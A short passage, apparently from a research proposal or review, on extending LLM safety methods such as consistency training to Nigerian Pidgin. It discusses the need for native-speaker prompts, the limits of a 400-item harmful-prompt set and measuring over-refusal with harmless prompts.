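Paul and colleagues, Bu and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues did not test any dialect or creole, and Chen and colleagues did not include an African language. Consistency training may be the easiest of these methods to try in Nigerian Pidgin, because it needs the same prompts in English and Pidgin but no Pidgin answers. It might also work better in Pidgin than in Hausa, since models understand Pidgin fairly well.

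Native speakers would have to write the Pidgin prompts. The 400 harmful prompts from Anyanwu and colleagues are a small set, and a model trained on them could no longer be tested fairly on the same prompts. The training would also need harmless prompts to limit and measure over-refusal.
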